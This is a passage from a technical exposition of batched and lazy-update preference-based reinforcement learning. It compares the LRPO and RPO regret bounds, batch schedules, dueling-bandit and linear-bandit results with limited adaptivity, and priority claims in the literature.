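Forbidding such reactions can make computation much harder, because the learner has to plan its exploration in advance. Many strictly batched bandit algorithms do this with a G-optimal design, a distribution over options that keeps the largest remaining uncertainty small. In a test by Yu and Oh with 100 options per round, 30 features and 10,000 rounds, BLCE took 1.6 seconds on average, while two strictly batched methods took 77 and 2,987 seconds. The algorithms also differ in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to reacting to unlabelled data.

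The table gives the consequences of each restriction taken alone.

| Restriction | Can annotators work concurrently? | Does it save policy training? | May the learner react to unlabelled data within a batch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batched feedback | Yes | Not by itself | Yes |
| Rare parameter updates | Yes, if no other decision in the interval uses new labels | Only if the policy changes no more often than the estimate | Yes |
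| Rare policy switches | Not necessarily, since labels may determine when to switch | Yes, if the learner trains a policy only when it switches | Only by switching policy, which ends the batch |
| Strictly batched | Yes | Yes, unless the rule draws a new policy each round | No, although unlabelled data may determine when the batch ends |

### Three kinds of schedule

The schedule, which determines when an interval ends, is a separate choice. Yu and Oh distinguish a static grid, an adaptive grid and the rare-switching schedule of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues.

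With a static grid, the learner fixes all update times before round 1. Wang and colleagues use equal intervals for their batch algorithm, so 10,000 runs in ten batches mean an update every 1,000 runs. Ruan and colleagues let the intervals grow. Over 10,000 rounds, their simplest algorithm would close batches after rounds 100, 1,000 and 3,162, and the fourth batch would last until the end. A static grid helps a team that has to book annotators in advance, but it closes each batch on schedule even if the trajectories in it are nearly all alike.

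On an adaptive grid, the learner chooses the length of each batch when the batch begins, using what it has learned from earlier batches, and can't change it while the batch is running. Zhang and colleagues use this schedule for the case without real-time monitoring, where the learner couldn't react to the current batch anyway.

A data-triggered schedule lets the learner decide after each round whether to continue. The determinant rule works this way, as does the rule in *Logarithmic Switching Cost in Reinforcement Learning beyond Linear MDPs* (2023), which updates the exploration policy when the information gain has doubled. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that intervals of variable length can be difficult to implement, and some researchers therefore require deployments of similar size. LRPO's batches vary widely in size, growing from two pairs to about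 670 in the earlier example with ten features.

Static and adaptive grids never need the current batch's labels to determine when the batch ends, but a data-triggered schedule might. The second algorithm of Wang and colleagues keeps a separate matrix for each step of a run and switches policy when any matrix's determinant has grown by a set factor. This trigger depends only on the states visited and the actions taken. The rewards arrive immediately in their setting, but the algorithm doesn't use them until the next switch, so they could arrive in batches instead.

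### A new policy every round

LRPO rarely updates its parameters. In the same ten-feature example, it revises its estimate at most 99 times in 10,000 rounds. It also works under batched feedback, because it uses no label from a batch until the batch closes.

By Wang and colleagues' formula, however, LRPO can switch policy up to 9,999 times in the same run, because each round draws new weights and usually produces a new policy. LRPO is therefore far outside the class of algorithms that rarely switch policy.

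Despite these switches, LRPO is strictly batched in Yu and Oh's sense. Their test concerns only the rule for acting, regardless of the schedule, and LRPO follows the same rule throughout a batch: it draws weights from a fixed Gaussian, plans for them, and runs the resulting policy against a fixed comparator. The trajectories in the batch affect only when it ends. This assumes that the RL oracle starts from scratch each time. If each training run continued from the previous round's policy, earlier rounds in the batch would influence later ones, though still without using any labels.

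LRPO comes close to the "batch learning" of Ruan and colleagues but does not fit it, because its batches have no pre-defined length. Drawing a policy at random from a fixed distribution at the start of each run could count as following one randomized policy, in which case LRPO would switch policies only when a batch closes. Work on switching costs usually avoids this question. *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process* (2021) considers only deterministic policies, and *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives historical reasons for that restriction. The choice of definition does not change how much computation LRPO needs.

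In principle, LRPO could use its unlabelled trajectories as BLCE does, by finding the policy that best explores the directions its current batch has covered poorly. In a bandit problem, this requires comparing a list of options, but with policies it requires maximizing a norm of average features, the same intractable problem that RPO uses random sampling to avoid.

### One policy for a thousand rounds

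Suppose an agent tries out a new policy against a trusted one and withdraws it the first time an annotator prefers the trusted policy's trajectory. If the new policy wins 99.9 per cent of comparisons, it stays in use for about a thousand rounds on average. The agent therefore rarely switches policy, and if it refits its reward estimate only when it switches, it rarely updates its parameters either. But any label could end the trial, so the agent has to read each one before starting the next round, and only one of fifty annotators can work at a time.

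The agent could instead run fifty rounds with the current policy, have all fifty pairs labelled at once and then check for a loss. It would sometimes keep a bad policy for up to 49 rounds too long. Ruan and colleagues describe a general conversion of this kind, which turns any algorithm with at most $M$ policy switches into one in which $n$ agents learn in parallel at full speed. The conversion adds at most $Mn$ to the total regret, or 5,000 for 100 switches and 50 agents.

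The conversion requires the agents to share their results after every step. A batch learning algorithm needs communication only when a batch ends, and $n$ agents can complete its $T$ steps in at most $T/n + M$ units of time, where $M$ is now the number of batches. An agent that rarely switches policies thus loses little by acting before the latest labels arrive, but annotators can work in parallel only if it does so.

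### Labels that arrive late and out of order

Suppose the agent produces a new pair every 1.2 seconds, each of fifty annotators needs a minute per label, and the agent refits its estimate whenever a label arrives. About fifty pairs are always out for labelling, which keeps all fifty annotators busy, yet this learner satisfies none of the four restrictions. Its labels don't arrive at the ends of intervals, its estimate changes with every label, its policy may change every round, and it can react to anything it has seen. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) accordingly lists delayed feedback separately from switching costs and limits on the number of rounds.

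The order in which labels arrive doesn't affect the estimate, because the log-likelihood is a sum over comparisons. But if labelling time depends on the answer, an estimate made before the whole batch is labelled can be biased. For example, if annotators are quick to say the new policy is better but hesitate to call it worse, the labels received so far will make it look better than it is. Waiting for the whole batch, as LRPO does, removes this bias.

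### A fixed dataset

In the offline setting, the team collects all trajectory pairs before learning starts. All annotators can work at once, and the acting policy never changes in response to a label. The dataset is a single batch, but the learner may train hundreds of policies on it without running any of them. Ruan and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning researchers often call this setting "batch learning", a term the Ruan paper uses very differently.

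Offline learning allows comparisons to be labelled in parallel, but it cannot use earlier labels to choose later comparisons. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues object that it works only if the dataset is already diverse and informative, so whoever collects the data must solve the exploration problem.

Developers of language models often repeat the offline procedure several times. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a periodic version that gathers comparisons with a fixed model, trains a new reward model and language model from their starting points on all the data so far, and then gathers more comparisons with the new model. Each period lasts 400 "batches", which in that paper are small groups of comparisons, so a whole period corresponds to one batch in LRPO's sense. The same static grid determines the delays in labels, parameters and policy.

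Schlaginhaufen and colleagues believe that LRPO is the first method to support parallel queries in online preference-based reinforcement learning. But periodic training also allows parallel queries, and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* cites work from 2022 for the benefits of periodic training, so the claim is safer if limited to algorithms with proven regret bounds.

### The delay that lets annotators work concurrently

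"Lazy policy updates" is therefore a loose name for what LRPO does, because LRPO updates its policy every round. The cautious agent keeps its policy for a thousand rounds, but it leaves most annotators idle. "Lazy parameter updates" describes LRPO more accurately but still doesn't identify the general condition, since the agent with late labels refits its estimate constantly.

Up to $m$ pairs can be awaiting labels at once if, in every round $t$, the agent can decide whether to run the round and choose both policies using only the labels from rounds up to $t - m$. It may use unlabelled data from any earlier round. RPO has $m = 1$, the agent with late labels has $m$ of about 50, and for a fixed dataset $m$ is the number of pairs. In LRPO, the number of pairs that can await labels at once grows within each batch, from one in the first round to the whole batch when it closes.

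## What acting on old labels costs in regret

Late in a long LRPO batch, the agent is acting on an estimate that ignores hundreds or even thousands of its most recent comparisons. The regret bound nevertheless grows only by a constant factor. For any $C > 0$ and $\lambda > 1$, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(T) \le c\,\big(\log(dT/\delta)\big)^{3/2}\,\sqrt{(1+C)\,\kappa d^3 T}$$

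for some constant $c$. This is the RPO bound multiplied by $\sqrt{1+C}$, which is 1.41 for $C = 1$, 2 for $C = 3$ and 3.16 for $C = 9$. The choice of which pairs to label adds another constant, which the version without selection avoids.

### Why an old design matrix is good enough

In each round, the agent's loss is at most the uncertainty of its comparison times the radius of the region from which it draws its weights. RPO measures that uncertainty with an up-to-date design matrix. LRPO has to use $V_s$, the matrix from the start of the batch, because its estimate reflects only the labels it had then. Every direction looks at least as uncertain under $V_s$ as under $W_t$, which also includes the unlabelled pairs, and the proof depends on how much larger the uncertainty under $V_s$ can get.

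The answer is that, as long as $\det W_t \le (1+C)\det V_s$, every direction $x$ satisfies

$$\|x\|^2_{V_s^{-1}} \le (1+C)\,\|x\|^2_{W_t^{-1}}.$$

To see why, express the new matrix in units of the old one:

$$M = V_s^{-1/2}\, W_t\, V_s^{-1/2}.$$

New pairs only add to the design matrix, so $M$ is the identity plus a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and all eigenvalues of $M$ are at least 1. Their product is $\det W_t / \det V_s$, which is at most $1+C$. Since every eigenvalue is at least 1, none can exceed the product, so the largest is also at most $1+C$.

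Let $u = V_s^{-1/2}x$. The squared uncertainty of $x$ is $\|u\|^2$ under the old matrix and $u^\top M^{-1} u$ under the new one. The largest eigenvalue of $M$ is at most $1+C$, so the new squared uncertainty is at least $\|u\|^2/(1+C)$. Multiplying by $1+C$ gives the inequality.

In the cart example, the labelled comparisons give $V_s$ the diagonal entries 11 and 1. Suppose $C = 1$ and the agent collects one pair that differs by 1 in force. The diagonal entries of $W_t$ are then 11 and 2. Its determinant is 22, which equals the threshold, so the batch stays open. The squared uncertainty about force is 1 under the old matrix and 0.5 under the new one, a ratio of 2. For time upright, it is 1/11 under both. The inequality is therefore tight when all the new information concerns a single direction.

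The inequality also holds for the pair that pushes the determinant over the threshold. The agent checks the determinant before each round and adds the new pair afterwards, so the determinant of the matrix it acts on is never out of date by more than a factor of $1+C$.

### Adding up the rounds

As in the proof for RPO, the determinant can grow only so much over a run, which limits the total uncertainty. Because any number $u$ between 0 and 1 is at most $2\log(1+u)$, the squared uncertainties that don't exceed 1 satisfy

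$$\sum_t \|x_t\|^2_{W_t^{-1}} \le 2d\log\left(1 + \frac{TX^2}{\lambda d}\right).$$

This sum is called the elliptical potential. The squared uncertainty can exceed 1 in only a limited number of rounds, and that limit doesn't grow with $T$.

Replacing $W_t$ with $V_s$ multiplies the sum by at most $1+C$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives, as before,

$$\sum_t \|x_t\|_{V_s^{-1}} \le \sqrt{(1+C)\,T \cdot 2d\log\left(1 + \frac{TX^2}{\lambda d}\right)},$$

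apart from the few rounds with very high uncertainty. Multiplying by the radius, which is of order $\sqrt{\kappa d}\cdot\sqrt d$ as in RPO, gives the theorem.

Regret depends on the average features of the policies, but the design matrix contains the features of individual trajectories. The norm of an average is never greater than the average of the norms, so the expected uncertainty of a trajectory pair is at least the uncertainty of the two policies. Freedman's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of random quantities differs from its expected value, then implies that the expected uncertainties add up to at most twice the observed ones, plus a term of order $\log(1/\delta)$. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* omits the factor $\sqrt{1+C}$ from one line of this step but includes it in the lemma that the line supports.

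### The comparator's share of the regret

Regret also counts the comparator policy. In RPO the comparator is the previous round's policy, so each policy counts half as the new policy and half as the comparator. A bound on the losses of the new policies therefore covers both, apart from the very first comparator. LRPO keeps the same comparator $\pi'$ for a whole batch, so the proof needs an extra step. It splits the comparator's loss in two:

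$$V^*_{\theta^*} - V^{\pi'}_{\theta^*} = \big(V^*_{\theta^*} - V^{\pi_t}_{\theta^*}\big) + \big(V^{\pi_t}_{\theta^*} - V^{\pi'}_{\theta^*}\big).$$

The first part is the new policy's loss, which the proof has already bounded. The second part can exceed $\varepsilon$ only because of estimation error, and inside the confidence ellipsoid the excess is at most $\beta_s\,\|\phi(\pi_t) - \phi(\pi')\|_{V_s^{-1}}$.

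The comparator's contribution depends on the same uncertainty as the rest of the bound, but without the extra factor for the random draw. With ten features, 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, it adds only about 0.1 per cent to the leading term. About 96 per cent of that term covers losses from pessimistic draws, because the proof guarantees only an 8.5 per cent chance of an optimistic draw in each round.

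### How much of the constant is slack

The factor $\sqrt{1+C}$ comes from assuming that the estimate is as out of date as the rule allows in every round. The estimate is actually up to date at the start of each batch and becomes outdated gradually.

In the earlier example with a single feature and $C = 1$, the batch of 4,096 pairs starts with a design matrix of 4,095. The lazy agent's uncertainty stays at $1/\sqrt{4095}$ for every pair and adds up to about 64 over the batch. If the matrix were updated after every pair, the sum would be about 53. The ratio of the two sums is 1.21, compared with 1.41 in the bound.

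For long batches with a single feature, the ratio is $(1+\sqrt{1+C})/2$. If the comparisons test ten directions evenly, each direction is out of date by a factor of at most $(1+C)^{1/10}$, and the ratio is much closer to 1.

| $C$ | Factor in the regret bound | Ratio with one feature | Ratio with ten evenly tested features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| 9 | 3.16 | 2.08 | 1.06 |

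These ratios assume that both agents make the same comparisons and use the same radius. They compare the terms that bound the regret, not the regret itself. The penalty is small with ten features because the batches are much shorter.

The same pattern holds in bandit problems without preferences. *Rarely-switching linear bandits* (2019) analyses policies that remain fixed linear functions of the observed covariates between updates, and finds the usual asymptotic regret up to constants. But matching a regret bound up to constants is a weaker guarantee when the bound itself is not optimal. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* points out that the known analysis of OFUL, the algorithm for which the determinant rule was invented, is asymptotically minimax-optimal only when the number of options is at least exponential in $d$.

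### Bounds for one label per round

The table below shows how sequential algorithms differ, which makes the delay factor easier to judge. It omits logarithms, and $H$ is the number of steps in a trajectory.

| Algorithm | Assumptions about the environment | Main terms of the regret bound | Can it be computed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL* | Finitely many states and actions | $\kappa d\sqrt T$, plus terms in the numbers of states and actions | No efficient method known |
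| Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop* | Transitions that mix known models linearly | $d_P\sqrt{HT} + d_T\sqrt T$ | No efficient method known |
| Wu and Sun | Transitions linear in the features | $d^3 H^{5/2}\sqrt{(\kappa + B^2)T}$ | Yes, in polynomial time |
| RPO | Any for which an RL oracle exists | $\sqrt{\kappa d^3 T}$ | Yes, given the oracle |
| LRPO | Any for which an RL oracle exists | $\sqrt{(1+C)\kappa d^3 T}$ | Yes, given the oracle |

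Pacchiano and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, but they don't require a trajectory's features to be a sum over its steps. In every round, their algorithm keeps all policies that no other policy clearly beats, then searches for the pair whose difference is most uncertain. This search also has to cover policies that depend on the whole history of a run. RPO uses random sampling to avoid this kind of search.

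Their preference term is nearly optimal in $d$ and $T$, because the known lower bounds of order $d\sqrt T$ for linear bandits also apply to learning from preferences. Ignoring logarithms and constants, RPO's bound is larger than $\kappa d\sqrt T$ by a factor of $\sqrt d$, because of its random draws, but smaller by a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$. It is therefore the smaller bound whenever $\kappa$ exceeds $d$. With ten features and $\kappa = 22{,}028$, it is about 47 times smaller.

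In the upper bound from *Human-in-the-loop*, $d_P$ is the number of features that describe the transitions and $d_T$ is the number that describe the preferences. Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $d_P\sqrt T + d_T\sqrt T$, so the upper bound is larger by only a factor of $\sqrt H$ in the transition term. They conjecture that a more careful analysis could remove this factor.

Their linear bound does not contain the constant $\kappa$ only because they assume that the probability of winning is linear in the features. Their general theorem also covers the Bradley–Terry model, but the preference term then grows in proportion to the ratio between the steepest and the flattest slope of $\sigma$, which is $\kappa/4$.

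Their regret is also in different units, because it adds up shortfalls in the probability of winning rather than in value. Pacchiano and colleagues show that value regret is between 2 and about 7.4 times the average shortfall in the probability of winning when the weights and the trajectory features have length at most 1. With larger rewards, the two may not be so closely related, since the probability can fall short by at most one half however bad the policy is. Chen and colleagues describe their algorithm as computationally inefficient, and attribute this to preferences that can depend on the whole trajectory.

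Wu and Sun's algorithm avoids both intractable searches by adding Gaussian noise to its estimates of the reward and of future value, then planning by dynamic programming. Their regret sums the losses of the two policies instead of averaging them, so it should be halved for a direct comparison with RPO. Even after halving, its dependence on the number of features $d$ is much steeper, at $d^3$ compared with $d^{3/2}$ for RPO. With $d = 10$, these factors are 1,000 and about 32.

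This comparison is biased towards RPO, however, because RPO's regret counts only the $T$ trajectory pairs that the agent collects for comparison. The oracle may need many more runs to train each policy, but these don't count towards regret. Wu and Sun's algorithm plans with the trajectories from its rounds, so its bound includes the regret from learning how the environment behaves. Excluding the oracle's runs may therefore explain some of the difference between $d^3$ and $d^{3/2}$.

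Waiting for labels adds little to the regret bound compared with these differences. With ten features, RPO's use of random draws instead of optimism increases the bound by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$. A lazy agent would need $C = 9$ to increase it by the same factor.

### From regret to a good final policy

A team can get a single good policy from a low-regret run by picking a round at random and tossing a coin to choose between that round's new policy and its comparator. The chosen policy's expected suboptimality is exactly $R(T)/T$, by the definition of regret.

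If the sequential bound is $K\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms, the lazy bound is $K\sqrt{(1+C)T}$. For an expected suboptimality of at most $\eta$, it is enough that

$$\frac{K\sqrt{(1+C)T}}{T} \le \eta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad T \ge (1+C)\,\frac{K^2}{\eta^2}.$$

Under the lazy bound, guaranteeing the same accuracy therefore takes $1+C$ times as many rounds. If the sequential bound guarantees a target after 10,000 rounds, the lazy bound guarantees it after 20,000 rounds with $C = 1$, 40,000 with $C = 3$ and 100,000 with $C = 9$. If annotators label every pair, the number of labels increases by the same factor. With $C = 1$, a 1.41-fold increase in the regret bound means twice as many labels, which is a substantial cost for a team that pays for each one.

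If the team knows $T$ in advance, it can pick the round at random before training starts and save only that round's policy, instead of storing thousands. It may still pick a bad policy, but because suboptimality is never negative, at most a tenth of the policies can have a suboptimality ten or more times the average.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a more direct guarantee for the pure-exploration variant of RPO, that the policy it plans for its average estimate is suboptimal by at most order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3/T}$, up to logarithms. The proof bounds the error of the average estimate for any two policies the oracle might have to choose between. For each round, this error is at most $2\beta_t$ times the largest uncertainty about any policy relative to the comparator. With probability at least 8.5 per cent, a random draw makes the agent run a policy whose advantage under the drawn weights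 is at least that large, up to the oracle's error. The uncertainty about policies the agent never runs therefore can't remain much larger than the uncertainty about those it does run, which falls over time by the elliptical potential argument.

Reaching an accuracy of $\eta$ thus takes on the order of $\kappa d^3/\eta^2$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compare this with a 2023 reduction by Wang, Liu and Jin, which also uses an RL oracle but needs on the order of $\kappa^2 d^3/\eta^2$ labels.

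This guarantee covers only the sequential algorithm. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested lazy versions of pure exploration but did not prove a bound for them. The determinant inequality doesn't depend on where the draws are centred, so a similar bound with $1+C$ times as many rounds seems plausible. Until someone proves one, a team that wants a guarantee for a lazy learner's final policy has to use the regret version and draw a policy at random.

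### Limits of the theorem

The theorems for LRPO and RPO both give upper bounds on regret, and the ratio of two upper bounds doesn't determine the ratio of the actual regrets. On a given task, LRPO's regret might be much less than $\sqrt{1+C}$ times RPO's, or no higher than RPO's.

The constants are also far too large for the bound to predict regret in practice. In an easy problem with ten features, where the weights and the trajectory features have length at most 1, $\kappa$ is only 9.5. With $\lambda = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 rounds, the explicit constants in the appendix give a regret bound of about 95 million for RPO. The values of two policies in this problem differ by at most 2, so the regret over those rounds can't exceed 20,000. The bound doesn't drop below this limit of 2 per round until about two trillion rounds.

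Longer feature vectors make the constants even worse. With per-step features of length 1, an effective horizon of 100 and $\lambda = 1$, the allowance for the few rounds of very high uncertainty multiplies the bound by more than 200. Raising $\lambda$ shrinks this factor but widens the confidence ellipsoid. Wu and Sun's bound has a similar weakness, a separate term of order $d^{17/2}H^{11/2}(\kappa+B^2)^{3/2}$. With ten features and ten steps, $d^{17/2}H^{11/2}$ alone is $10^{14}$.

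The regret bounds for RPO and LRPO both grow with $\kappa$, which is of order $e^{2BLH_\gamma}$ and so increases exponentially with the effective horizon $H_\gamma$. If per-step rewards lie between −0.05 and 0.05, raising the discount $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the effective horizon to 200 and raises $\kappa$ from about 22,000 to about 485 million. This change increases the bound by a factor of about 150, far more than any reasonable choice of $C$ would.

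The bound also covers losses on trajectory pairs that annotators never label, such as the 1,810 in the unfinished last batch of the single-feature example.

Finally, the proof assumes that the reward is linear in the chosen features and that the Bradley–Terry model describes the labels. Suppose people also dislike a cart that drifts towards the end of its track, but no feature records its position. The design matrix doesn't reflect this omission, so the determinant rule may indicate that the reward is well tested when an important part is missing. If the policies that look best under the available features each lose 0.5 in value because of drifting, regret grows by 0.5 per round, and the guarantee of order $\sqrt T$ no longer holds. RPO has the same problem.

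## How few rounds of labelling can suffice

LRPO determines when to close each batch as it runs, but a team may face a fixed limit on the number of batches, perhaps because its annotators are available on only five days. The loss in performance from such a limit is best understood for dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly compares two of $K$ options. This setting has no trajectories or features, only an unknown probability, for each pair of options, that one beats the other.

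### Dueling bandits in a limited number of batches

In *Batched Dueling Bandits* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022), the learner makes $T$ comparisons in at most $B$ batches and must choose all the comparisons in a batch before it sees any of their results. If the best option beats option $j$ with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon_j$, then $\varepsilon_j$ is the gap of option $j$. The regret of a comparison is the average gap of the two options compared.

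Their simplest algorithm compares every pair of remaining options about $T^{r/B}$ times in batch $r$. It then discards any option that has lost to another by more than a margin that allows for chance. The algorithm needs only a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one more often than not. Its expected regret is at most

$$3K\,T^{1/B}\log(6TK^2B)\sum_{j:\,\varepsilon_j>0}\frac{1}{\varepsilon_j}.$$

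The factor $T^{1/B}$ arises because each batch is $T^{1/B}$ times as long as the one before, and if an option narrowly survives one batch, the learner has to keep comparing it until the end of the next. For a million comparisons, $T^{1/B}$ is 1,000 with two batches, 100 with three, 10 with six and about 2 with twenty.

Suppose there are five options, and the best beats each of the other four 55 per cent of the time, while those four are equally good. With six batches, the learner compares each of the ten pairs 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times in the first four. The margin is about 0.10 after the third batch and 0.03 after the fourth, so the learner almost certainly eliminates the inferior options after the fourth, and total regret is about 4,400. With two batches, the first has only 1,000 comparisons per pair, so the inferior options remain until the end and total regret is about 40,000. Three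 batches happen to do as well as six here, because the second also has 10,000 comparisons per pair. The factor $T^{1/B}$ allows for gaps that suit the batch sizes less well.

Comparing all pairs is wasteful if the options can be ranked consistently. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also study preferences that meet two conditions, both of which hold in the Bradley–Terry model. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the gap between two options is at least as large as the gap between either of them and any option ranked between them. The stochastic triangle inequality limits it to at most the sum of those two smaller gaps. The learner can then pick a random sample of about $\sqrt K$ options, find the best of them and test the rest against it. This reduces the worst-case regret from order $K^2T^{1/B}\log T/\varepsilon_{\min}$ to order $KB\,T^{1/B}\log T/\varepsilon_{\min}$, where $\varepsilon_{\min}$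 is the smallest positive gap, but takes up to $2B+1$ batches.

No algorithm can avoid the factor $T^{1/B}$ altogether. For any algorithm with at most $B$ batches, Agarwal and colleagues construct a problem on which its expected regret is at least of order

$$\frac{K\,T^{1/B}}{B^2\,\varepsilon_{\min}}.$$

This lower bound is informative only for small $B$. For a million comparisons, $T^{1/B}/B^2$ is 250 with two batches but 0.28 with six. With six batches, the known lower bound for sequential learners, of order $K\log T/\varepsilon_{\min}$, is higher than this one.

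With about $\log T$ batches, $T^{1/B}$ is a constant, but for a general Condorcet winner the upper bound still contains $K^2\log T$, compared with $K\log T$ for the best sequential algorithms. The same three researchers nearly closed this gap later that year in *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022). Their algorithm picks as its candidate the option that has convincingly defeated the most others. It compares the options that the candidate has defeated only with the candidate, and compares all others with every remaining option. The best option soon becomes the candidate and stays there, so the algorithm no longer needs to compare every pair. With $\log T$ batches, the $K^2$ term in the regret then no longer grows with $T$.

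This improvement needs a reasonable number of batches, because the regret bound includes a term of order $T^{2/B}K^2$. With $B = 2$ batches, that term is larger than the regret of choosing at random for the whole run. The lower bound also implies that achieving regret of order $K/\varepsilon_{\min}$, up to powers of $\log T$, requires at least about $\log T/\log\log T$ batches.

### Was LRPO the first to ask in parallel?

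In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues claim to be the first with parallel queries, even in "settings as simple as dueling bandits". The claim is wrong for dueling bandits, because the batched algorithms of Agarwal and colleagues appeared three years earlier. Those algorithms have proven regret bounds, so the claim would still be wrong if it were limited to algorithms with such bounds. The paper doesn't cite the work of Agarwal and colleagues.

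The claim also needs qualifying for trajectories. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collect all trajectory pairs before requesting any labels, and point out that annotators can then work in parallel. But their algorithm requests labels only once, and it guarantees the quality of the final policy, not low regret.

LRPO may still be the first algorithm with a proven regret bound that compares trajectories in general Markov decision processes, labels them in parallel, and then repeats the process using what it has learned. The papers discussed here don't contradict this narrower claim, but they are only part of the literature. The dueling-bandit algorithms can't replace LRPO, because they would have to treat every policy as a separate option, which would make $K$ far too large.

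### Five batches for a million rounds

When options are described by features, the learner doesn't have to test each one separately, and far fewer batches can suffice. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* studies contextual bandits whose rewards are linear in the options' features. If the sets of options are drawn independently from one distribution, about $\log\log T$ batches are enough for regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

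The simplest algorithm in the paper ends its batches after rounds $T^{1/2}$, $T^{3/4}$, $T^{7/8}$ and so on. In each round, it discards options that its earlier estimates show to be inferior and picks one of the rest at random. To see why the grid works, ignore the number of features and assume that an estimate from $n$ rounds leads to a loss of about $1/\sqrt n$ per round. For a million rounds, the grid gives five batches:

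| Batch | Last round | Rounds in the batch | Loss per round | Loss in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 31,623 | 30,623 | 0.032 | 968 |
| 3 | 177,828 | 146,205 | 0.0056 | 822 |
| 4 | 421,697 | 243,869 | 0.0024 | 578 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 578,303 | 0.0015 | 891 |

The loss in each batch is at most $\sqrt T = 1{,}000$, because a batch that starts with a more accurate estimate can be proportionally longer. The total loss is about 4,260, compared with about 2,000 for a learner that updates after every round.

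Zhang and colleagues determine the best possible regret for every number of batches $M$, up to logarithmic factors. When the number of rounds $T$ is large compared with the number of features, this regret grows as $T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}$. The table gives this factor for a million rounds. The learner waits for feedback $M-1$ times, because it doesn't wait after the last batch.

| Batches | Waits for feedback | Growth of regret | For $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
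|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $T$ | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2 | $T^{4/7}$ | 2,683 |
| 4 | 3 | $T^{8/15}$ | 1,585 |
| 5 | 4 | $T^{16/31}$ | 1,250 |
| No limit | Up to 999,999 | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first few waits for labels. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm gets this benefit whenever the number of rounds, $T$, is at least the number of features, $d$. They report that the earlier algorithm with $\log\log T$ batches needs $T$ to be at least of order $d^{32}$, or about $10^{32}$ rounds for ten features.

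These results don't contradict the need for about $\log T$ batches in dueling bandits, because the two use different standards for regret. If every gap is 0.1, a sequential learner's regret grows only as $K\log T/0.1$, so a first batch of 1,000 comparisons per pair may already be too long to match that. The grid above only has to keep regret near $\sqrt T$ on the hardest problems, which is always possible with a first batch of $\sqrt T$ rounds.

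### Why the determinant rule needs more

With $T = 10^6$ rounds, $d = 10$ features, feature differences of length 1 and $\lambda = C = 1$, the determinant rule may close up to 166 batches. This limit is of order $d\log T$, whereas the number of batches on the grid doesn't depend on $d$.

The grid relies on past options being representative of future ones. Suppose all options differ only in time upright until round 421,697, and differ in force from then on. A learner on the grid must then choose among them for 578,303 rounds without any feedback on force. The determinant rule would close the batch once enough comparisons of force had accumulated, and it needs no assumption about where the options come from.

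When an adversary chooses the options, a learner whose batches are fixed in advance needs at least on the order of $\sqrt T$ batches for optimal regret, or about 1,000 in a million rounds. Ruan and colleagues show that a learner that can choose when to switch policy still needs at least on the order of $d\log T/\log(d\log T)$ switches. The determinant rule therefore makes nearly as few updates as possible against an adversary, but it may update far more often than necessary when options are drawn independently.

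In a 2026 paper, Yu and Oh extend the results for independent draws. Their algorithm, BLCE, explores uncertain options and uses all earlier estimates to discard options. It spends the rest of each later interval on the options with the highest estimated reward. Its regret is optimal up to logarithmic factors, both when there are few options and when their number is exponential in $d$. For a million rounds, its schedule has nine intervals, because the intervals start out shorter than those in the grid above.

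BLCE needs a weaker condition than full independence. Given everything that happened before an interval, the option sets in that interval and the next must follow the same distribution, and each must be independent of what the learner has seen since the interval began. This allows some dependence on what happened before the interval, but rules out an adversary who changes the options straight after an update.

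Another of their algorithms, BGLE, covers generalized linear rewards, where the average reward is a fixed curve applied to the weighted sum of the features. Logistic feedback is one example. $\log\log T$ updates still suffice for this class. The main term of the regret bound is of order $d\sqrt T$ and doesn't contain the worst-case constant $\kappa$. But another term contains $e^{8RS}d^2T^{1/3}$, where $R$ is the largest reward and $S$ the largest length of the weight vector. With $R = S = 1$, ten features and a million rounds, this product is about 30 million, although regret can't exceed one million.

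BGLE also has the wrong objective for choosing pairs. If the options were trajectory pairs and a win for the first trajectory counted as a reward of 1, the algorithm would learn to compare the best trajectory with the worst. A fixed comparator would solve this, but its poor performance would then add to the learner's regret in every round. The result suggests that logistic labels do not prevent rare updates, but it is not a regret bound for preference learning.

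### Reinforcement learning with rewards

Wang and colleagues study a capped number of batches in linear Markov decision processes, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in known features. The agent observes rewards instead of preferences. In this setting $T$ counts individual steps, and each run has $H$ of them. With $B$ batches of equal length, the regret is at most of order

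$$\sqrt{d^3H^3T} + \frac{dHT}{B},$$

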